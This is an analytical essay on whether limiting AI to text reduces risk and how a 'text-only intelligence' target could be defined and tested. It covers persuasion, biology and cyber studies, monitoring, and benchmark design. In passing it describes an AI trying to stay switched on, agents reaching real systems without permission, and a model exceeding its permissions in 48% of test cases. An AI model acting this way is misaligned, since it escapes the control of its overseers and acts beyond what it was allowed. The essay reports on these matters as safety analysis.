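Gwern also argues that there is pressure to adopt agents, not that their adoption is certain. He accepts that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop it. Many ordinary tools have not become agents. A spreadsheet still does nothing until a person, or now an agent, opens it. For the four-minute letter that a solicitor writes from typed notes, an AI's ability to see would add nothing worth paying for.

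### Where the limit has held

Some strong models have stayed text-only for longer than one would expect, given the low cost of adding image input. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.0 were still competitive on written questions in March 2026. Their developers presumably thought improving text was a better use of their effort, or that customers who wanted help with code and documents could do without images. Either way, demand for wider abilities did not lead every developer to add them. But a model that lacks image input only because nobody has added it is poor evidence for a lasting limit, especially when its weights are public, like DeepSeek-V3.2's, and others can add it themselves.

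A text-only limit can come from restricted access rather than from a model's abilities. OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that could read images, but until September only OpenAI and a few partners could use that ability, and the public could send it only text. Liu and colleagues therefore had to describe each photograph in words when they used GPT-4 to create training examples for LLaVA, and they had to quote answers OpenAI had published when they compared the two models on pictures.

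OpenAI could maintain this limit because it kept the model on its own servers. Attaching an encoder as Liu and colleagues did requires inserting $H_v$ where the word embeddings go and adjusting $W$ according to the model's errors, and a service that accepts only typed text allows neither. Outsiders can still send captions, as Liu and colleagues also did, but captions are the weaker encoding.

Access also limits what a model can do with code. The three lines about "strawberry" have no effect until an interpreter runs them, and the developer decides whether there is an interpreter, what it may connect to, and which commands it refuses. Emmert-Streib's gates are also limits on access. They do not depend on the model's ignorance, so they remain in place as the model improves, although a more capable model may be better at finding gaps in them.

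Such limits need continuing work from the company that runs the system, which also faces the economic pressure that Gwern describes. OpenAI opened image input to the public when it chose to. A law or contract could make such a limit harder to lift, but neither can restore one on a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

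## Which risks a text-only limit removes

While it lasts, a text-only limit prevents harm that an AI system could do only with a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker or a motor. It does not prevent harm that someone can do by writing.

Preventing physical harm is the clearest reason for a text-only limit. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect robots to make an uncontrolled AI considerably more dangerous. Their main concern is loss of control, in which an AI pursues a goal nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. An AI that aims to stay switched on might try to end its dependence on the humans who could turn it off. It can't do that while it needs people to repair power lines, so keeping AI away from robots has some value.

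However, Bengio and colleagues warn that confining an AI to the internet restricts it less than people might think. Human hackers do a lot of damage using only a computer, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. An AI without robots could still pay people to do physical tasks, influence political leaders or attack infrastructure.

A text-only limit removes only some of the risks of surveillance and impersonation. A text-only system can't pick a face out of a crowd or imitate someone's voice on the phone, but it can still read a whole city's email and imitate someone's writing style. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, lists scams, spam, phishing and non-consensual deepfakes among the harms from machines that impersonate people. Of these, only deepfakes always require pictures or sound.

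Faking voices and recognising faces do not require general intelligence. As Aguirre notes, some of the most capable programs for recognising or generating speech and images are narrow. A criminal who wants to clone a voice can use one of these programs even if developers limit their general systems to text. The limit only keeps the general systems from adding to the problem.

A text-only limit would similarly protect only some jobs. Aguirre expects automation to reduce the value of some people's labour even if AI remains a tool. A text-only system could do much of a solicitor's work, though not a plumber's.

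### Persuasion and fraud

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations, run by researchers mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

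AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The groups included random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

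| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A program showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement and left them 4.1 points behind the AI.

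Limiting the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed worked better, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

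All of this happened in text, so a text-only limit would have prevented none of it. A face and a voice might make an AI more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. Limiting speed and length would apparently reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than limiting it to text. But the slowed AI still did as well as coached champions, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of it.

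In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas many people would leave an online chat with a stranger who wanted to discuss policy for 14 minutes. Because every persuader was a stranger, the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

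The fourth experiment is the closest of the four to fraud, because it involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

A swindler also has to persuade strangers to hand over money, often in writing. But the experiment did not test whether an AI could persuade people to send their savings to a fake bank, which is very different from giving a few pence to a well-known charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation. That matters more to a charity that wants regular donors than to a swindler, who may need only one payment.

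### Help with dangerous biology

Language models might help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the models help with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

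Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

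This is weak evidence that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. But so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

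In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. Given these results, a very large benefit from those models is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025.

The trial did not isolate the effect of text, since 60% of the participants given models sent them pictures. Those who sent more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that image input contributed little, because participants chose how many to send. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful source, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination better from a demonstration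 than from text.

Written advice may therefore be weak in biology, as it is for kneading dough. But the text-only limit applies to the AI and not to its user, who can still see, work with their hands and watch videos online. Expertise may be the main thing the user lacks, and a model can supply it in writing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A text-only limit would inconvenience users, who would have to describe a failed experiment in words instead of sending a photograph, but it would hardly stop them.

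### Cyber attack

Attacking a computer mostly involves reading and writing text, including code, commands and the computer's replies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives unusually direct evidence about text-only systems, although it compares models by whether their weights are public. It tested two models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

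Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that GLM-5.2 takes only text, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* also lists text as its input. DeepSeek's model card (2026) lists text as the only modality of V4-Pro.

One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, with problems suited to anyone from a technically minded beginner to someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

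The other part used simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at such work. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would do against a well-protected company.

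At these tasks, the best text-only models were thus only months behind leading models that accept pictures. As with the exam scores, the lack of image input may not explain the gap. The text-only models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later British and American test found Kimi K3, another model with public weights, ahead of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 can still do what it did in July, even though it no longer leads such models. The danger also extends beyond simulations, since in 2026 AI agents being tested reached real computer systems without permission.

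### Limits on something other than the medium

According to Bengio and colleagues, how far an AI can act as an agent depends on its intelligence (including what it knows), how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances (the range of actions open to it). A completely paralysed person may be brilliant and still have no affordances. A text-only limit reduces an AI's affordances, but it also rules out jobs such as reading X-rays. Other proposals restrict what an AI knows, what it is for, or whether it pursues goals at all.

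A limit by subject is the most direct protection against help with dangerous biology, since a system that never learned virology can't teach it. Blocking access to a subject the model has already learned works less well, because someone could still extract the knowledge. The choice of subject also matters. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and never acts by itself.

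Limiting a system's subject matter narrows what it can do and sometimes lowers the quality of its work. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but Aguirre points out that doing it safely requires extensive knowledge of the world. A medical system that had no information about money might recommend a treatment the patient couldn't afford.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, which limits each system to a bounded job, such as translating a document. A translation system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Some systems would have the job of developing new services. Together, the systems could eventually do almost anything, so the general intelligence would belong to the whole collection.

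This is meant to avoid the danger of a single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals of its own. Drexler claims that it sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. That seems optimistic if a person has to coordinate the services, since Gwern argued that the person becomes the slowest part. Drexler expects competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also concedes that his model brings "ample risks". Bad actors could use the services, and competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons, which is another form of the persuasion problem.

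Bengio and colleagues propose an AI without goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain what it observes, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It might estimate how likely a drug is to work, but it would not try to get anyone to take it. Since a forecast can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, the system could make its forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

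The aim is to prevent loss of control. The drawbacks are that people or other systems have to take all the actions, and that accurate probabilities may need very large amounts of computing power. Bengio and colleagues think the system could still speed up research by designing good experiments. They acknowledge that the design doesn't prevent misuse. Someone could ask the system what to do to reach a harmful goal, do it, report the result and ask again, which would make the system part of an agent.

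A Scientist AI could also check the actions of other systems. For a proposed action $a$, it would estimate the probability of a particular harm and let the action through only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. This is closer to what Emmert-Streib's gates need than his own tests for politeness and subject. The message that lists a drug's side effects and leaves out its benefits passes all four of his gates, but a good estimate of the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug would catch it. Nobody yet knows how to make such estimates reliable for every kind of harm.

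Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to stop companies from building systems that have all three. An auction bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is highly capable but narrow. He thinks systems with two of the properties are riskier than systems with one, but manageable with great care. Under his proposal, developers who combined all three would be liable by default for any harm, and the law would cap the computing power anyone could use.

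This proposal aims to prevent loss of control and the wholesale replacement of people by AI. Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by it, but he admits that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost". He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because a very general and very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A tool with no autonomy could still give a malicious person the skills of a team of chemists, so he wants strong restrictions on which systems developers may release to the public.

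Text-only intelligence is general and intelligent by definition, so under this scheme its safety depends on its autonomy. GPT-in-the-loop, the first of Emmert-Streib's designs, would have all three properties once it was good enough. His second design, LLM-PI, would lack autonomy because its user decides what to do with each answer. Both designs are text-only, which suggests that the risk of losing control depends less on the limit to text than on who takes the actions.

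### Whether text is easier to watch

A defender of the text limit can reply that the limit is useful even when it doesn't block an attack or a fraud, because a system with fewer channels is easier to monitor. The developer can keep a complete log, search it for signs of misuse, and ban users or change the system when something goes wrong. Video takes far more storage than text and is harder to search. Text has a smaller advantage over speech, since software can transcribe a phone call.

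Like any limit on access, this works only while the developer runs the system on its own computers. AISI points out that people can run a model with public weights where nobody is monitoring it, and can remove its safeguards. Both text-only models in the cyber comparison have public weights, so the argument about logging is weak for them.

Even a complete log may be too long for people to read. An AI that writes 294 words per reply produces about 1,800 words in a six-turn, 14-minute conversation. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute needs seven minutes to read them, so one person could keep up with about two such conversations at a time. Cyber work produces far more text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, for each attempt at a simulated network. Much of that may be the same text processed repeatedly, but if only a tenth were new, an attempt that used the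 full allowance would still take 500 hours to read.

Programs can do some of the reading. Hackenburg and colleagues used one to extract the factual claims from the persuaders' messages and check them by searching the web. Gestures or tone of voice would have been harder to check this way. A developer could use a similar program to stop a system that makes too many false claims, but it would help less against persuasion that relies on true claims. In the experiments, accurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones, so a conversation could change someone's mind on behalf of whoever paid for it and still pass every accuracy check.

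## How to define a restricted target

Testers need a definition of text-only intelligence they can apply before anyone can say that a system has reached it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning that the goal is possible in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be general has to be general. It must also be assessable, with clear subgoals and a metric that shows progress. Their table of failures includes OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. They call it inconsistent because it covers only paid work, and impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

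A text-only target passes the consistency test more easily than AGI does because it doesn't claim to be general. Whether it is feasible depends on how literally one reads "any" in "any intellectual task". Goldfeder and colleagues think no system with finite resources can perform well on an unlimited set of tasks, so it is safer to define the target by a finite list of fields.

One argument for a definition based on learning is that it has an obvious metric, the speed at which a system picks up a new task, while a definition based on performance has only an endless series of benchmarks. But the speed of learning depends on which new tasks the tester chooses, so a definition based on learning also needs a list of tasks.

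*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a more detailed checklist. It grades definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on each of five criteria, and doesn't add up the grades because a total would hide where definitions differ.

| Criterion | High if the definition | Low if the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | States a test or threshold whose result others can reproduce | Gives no condition under which a system would fail |
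| Generality | Requires breadth across domains fixed in advance, or transfer to conditions the system was not prepared for | Accepts success on tasks the claimant can select |
| Explicitness on autonomy | States whether it requires, excludes or grades autonomy, in terms an adjudicator can verify | Does not address autonomy |
| Reference standard and comparison class | States precisely whom or what the system must match | Leaves the standard implicit, or open to choice after the results are known |
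| Procedural stability | Fixes the threshold in advance, records each revision, applies it only to later cases and keeps old results interpretable | Allows changes after the fact or without a record |

A sixth item, which is not graded, is an audit of who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise the rules. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why this matters. According to public reporting, the 2019 terms let OpenAI itself decide whether it had reached AGI, even though commercial rights depended on the answer. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any announcement of AGI, and in April 2026 they stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

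Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can publicly settle a claim about AGI without an operative definition, a reference class, a task distribution and a certification rule. Emmert-Streib's sentence about text data supplies only the definition. On the checklist it would probably get "partial" for operationalizability and generality and "low" for the rest, since it leaves out autonomy, which human the system must match and how anyone may revise the definition. Other people might grade it differently. Aguilera Briones chose and graded all the examples alone, and no independent evaluators have tried the procedure.

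### What the limit applies to

A text-only limit can apply to a system's training data, its input, its output or the test used to evaluate it. Testing whether text alone can produce human-level ability requires training the system only on text. This limit is the hardest to check because developers rarely publish all their training data, and the text may include descriptions of pictures written by a multimodal model.

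Limiting a system's input and output to text suits someone who wants to monitor everything that goes in and out. This limit is also easier to check, since a tester can try to upload a photograph. Limiting only the output achieves little if the text can operate other programs. Limiting the test to text is enough for an employer who only wants to know how well a system writes contracts, and nearly every leading model qualifies under that definition.

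No person could meet a text-only limit on input, because people read with their eyes or fingers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing ten mental faculties, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore treat text perception as a separate sense that today's AI systems have and people lack. This sense is imperfect, as the models' trouble with spelling shows. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This standard compares understanding without requiring both to receive the text in the same way.

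### What counts as text

Code should count as text. Burnell and colleagues classify understanding code as text perception and writing it as text generation. Tables of numbers should count too, or the target would exclude most accounting. "Language" would be a riskier word than "text" because it also covers speech. The OECD includes both text and speech in its scale of AI language ability and acknowledges that the limits of language performance can be hard to define.

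Pictures encoded as text are the difficult case. In ARC puzzles, a solver must find the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. People normally see the colours, but developers often give language models a digit for each colour. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that receives the grids as comma-separated numbers, a format its developers chose after comparing nine. Models also receive ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, as text.

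Whether a puzzle is presented as text or as an image affects how well a model solves it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that people solved 73% of 480 such puzzles and that OpenAI's o3 did better when it received them as text. When the puzzles came as images, models had trouble even recognising the size of the grid. But text isn't always easier for a model. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models were on average 3.2% better at finding the rule from images than from text. They then applied the rule to text in both conditions.

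The program that encodes a task as text may also solve part of it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares several ways of presenting ARC-AGI-3 games. One program listed every cell and object correctly but scored 3 out of 28 against an answer key, because it left the model to work out what each object was for. Another included a guess about each object's role in the game and suggested a quick action to test the guess, and it scored 20. Both programs produced text, but the second had already interpreted much of the scene.

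A simple definition would exclude any text that stands in for a picture or a recording. If the definition instead allowed mechanical encodings and forbade interpretations, testers would argue about programs in between. The simpler rule excludes some legitimate written work, such as checking an image file for corrupted data, but it keeps the target close to what people do with text.

### Tools and attachments

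A model is rarely tested by itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines the harness, or scaffold, as everything around the model: its instructions, the tools it can call, how it gets their results, and how the software trims a long conversation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The harness's connection to the test also affects the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

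Banning tools makes it easier to attribute a result to the model. But lawyers use search and word processors at work, and in many commercial products outsiders can't separate the model from its tools. Burnell and colleagues therefore prefer to test the whole system. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of internet search if the system can look up the answers. At a minimum, they want the people it is compared with to have the same tools.

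*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several harnesses to judge the model itself, and treating the harness as part of the system to judge the product. For text-only intelligence, judging the product seems better, since the target concerns which tasks get done. A claim then has to specify the product exactly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists what a report should include, such as the model version, the harness, tool permissions, and the rules for retries and time limits.

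Tools can also give a text-only system a way to process images. In the o3 study, models that could run Python often used computer vision libraries to make up for their trouble with images. LLaVA also showed that an image encoder can be cheaply attached to a finished text model. A definition should therefore specify whether a system still qualifies after such an addition. Letting the original result stand is convenient but misleading if buyers get a different system. Requiring a new test after every change is expensive, because developers update harnesses constantly, but it ensures that the result describes the system people use.

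### The comparison group

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. A definition can set one by choosing a comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers the whole world population the ideal reference but warns that including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline may make "human-level" easier to reach.

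Neither group is much use for judging contracts, because most of its members can't write one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, compares systems with 24 experienced researchers. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two researchers attempted each task with the same time and computing power as the AI, and the best human attempt set the standard.

If the standard is the best attempt, it rises with the number of people who take part. On average, the better of two people from the same pool is at about the 67th percentile of that pool, and the best of five is at about the 83rd. A tester could make "expert level" harder to reach just by hiring more experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, requires evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

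Tests of the same group of people can support very different claims about human performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve every game, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because a game can be solvable even if many people fail it, and the score rewards using few moves. The standard for moves is the median among players who completed a level, so it excludes players who got stuck.

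### Sampling the tasks

A test can include only a small sample of the written tasks people do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 12.3% used only readily available data, and another 27.0% relied on such data in part. Random sampling played any part in 17.1%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Material chosen for convenience can mislead. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Hand-picked tasks can cover important or difficult cases, but the person picking them can also favour a particular system. Random sampling prevents this, but the results apply only to the collection sampled. For example, a sample from a collection of mostly customer complaints will also be mostly complaints.

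A reasonable compromise is to fix a list of fields in advance and draw tasks at random from each. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks kept private and independently audited, because a system that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested.

### Time, cost and the success rate

A system that takes six hours to fix a bug is less useful than one that takes a minute, and a system that costs more than a solicitor will not replace one. The argument for leaving speed and cost out of the definition is that computing gets cheaper, so a task that a system can do only slowly and expensively today may soon be practical.

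Spending more does not reliably improve results. On ARC-AGI-3's private games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% for $38,166 at a low one. Human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved programming task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. The typical failed attempt ran 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical success, so a moderate limit on length would mostly stop attempts that were already likely to fail.

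The required success rate can't be 100%, because no finite test could confirm it. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1% of tasks. A system that failed on exactly 1% would get through $n$ random tasks without a failure with probability $0.99^n$, so the tester needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 .$$

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, a system would have to complete 299 tasks in a row without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would have to complete nearly 3,000. Even if the threshold is less demanding, the tester should report the margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

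### Memory between tasks

A test that starts every task from scratch makes results easier to compare, but it leaves out most long projects, such as a lawyer's six-month case.

Memory can greatly change a score, even within one game. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the standard harness as if the conditions were the same.

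A definition therefore has to say what the system may carry forward: nothing, its own notes, its private reasoning, or changes to its weights. Allowing notes is the easiest option to apply fairly, because people keep notes too.

### Keeping ability apart from safety

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. The two need separate tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This was the developer's own test of one kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't establish that Astra is safe in general. It also doesn't measure how well Astra writes contracts.

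The name "text-only" sounds like a precaution, so it is easy to confuse a system's ability with its safety. A definition should therefore state that passing shows only ability. A claim about safety would have to name the harm, the safeguards in place and the evidence that they work.

### A worked definition

The following definition is only an illustration, and others could reasonably choose different numbers. A system has text-only intelligence if it satisfies every clause.

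| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Limit | The system accepts only text and returns only text, directly or through its tools. Its training data may include anything. |
| Text | Ordinary language, code, mathematical notation and tables count. Characters that encode or describe a picture or recording for the system's use do not. |
| Tools | The system and the people it competes with may use a text editor, stored files and a code interpreter, without internet access. |
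| Autonomy | A person gives the system each assignment. It need not choose its own goals, but nobody may help it afterwards. |
| Comparison group | Five people with at least three years' paid experience in the field attempt each task. Three other professionals rank all six results without knowing who or what produced them. |
| Tasks | The tester lists 20 fields before seeing any system's results, then draws 50 unpublished assignments at random from a collection for each field. Ten of the 50 are projects with weekly sessions over four weeks. |
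| Time and cost | The system has the same deadline as the people and may not cost more to run than the average fee paid to one of them. |
| Success | The system equals or beats the median of the five people on at least 25 of the 50 tasks in every field. |
| Memory | The system also equals or beats the median on at least 100 of the 200 projects. The tester does not supply material from earlier sessions again, but the system may keep notes. |
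| Attachments | A pass covers only the exact system tested. Adding a tool, an encoder or a new form of memory requires a new test under every clause. |
| Safety | A pass is not evidence that the system is safe. |

A forecasting question would resolve "yes" if, by 31 December 2030, a testing body with no financial interest in the result publishes a report that a system passed, along with the scores and a description of the system. It would resolve "no" if at least one system took the full test and none passed. If nobody ran the test, the question would have no result, so that a lack of funding is not counted as a lack of ability. Developers and critics could appeal within 60 days, and any change to the rules would apply only to later tests.

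We would expect a typical professional to succeed half the time. A sixth person from the same pool would be equally likely to finish in any of the six places, and would beat the median of the other five by finishing in the top three.

Requiring success in every field makes the test harder. A system that beat the median exactly half the time would fall short in nearly half of the fields by bad luck. To have a 95% chance of passing in all 20, it would need to succeed on about 68% of tasks in each, assuming the results are independent.

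The test would also be expensive. If the short tasks take people three hours on average and the projects take 20, the comparison would require 32,000 hours of professional work, which would cost $1.92 million at $60 an hour. Employers would have to agree to share the assignments, so even a random sample would miss work they consider too confidential.

### Three cases

Suppose a chat-only model equals or beats the median professional on 36 of the 40 short tasks in each field, within the limits on time and cost. It starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones and has nowhere to keep notes, so it fails nearly all the projects. It still meets the 25-task threshold in every field, but the memory clause disqualifies it.

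The same model with a command line can run the permitted programs, save notes to files at the end of one session and read them at the start of the next. If this lets it match or beat the median on 120 of the 200 projects, it qualifies, but only because the tools clause allows those files.

The third system is a multimodal model with the same command line. The tester gives it only text, and it gets the same scores. It doesn't qualify, because it can accept pictures and the limit clause covers the inputs a system accepts, whether or not the test uses them.

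| System | Verdict | Deciding clause | Change that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model | Does not qualify | Memory | Remove the separate threshold for projects |
| Same model with a command line | Qualifies | Tools | Forbid stored files |
| Multimodal model tested only on text | Does not qualify | Limit | Require only the test to be in text |

If the limit clause said "the test uses only text", the multimodal model would qualify without any change to the model or its scores. Under the original wording, the model with the command line would lose its status if someone attached an image encoder so that it could read photographs, even if it still wrote just as well. That makes sense if the definition is meant to identify systems with few channels to monitor, but the wording that limits only the test is better for measuring ability at written work.
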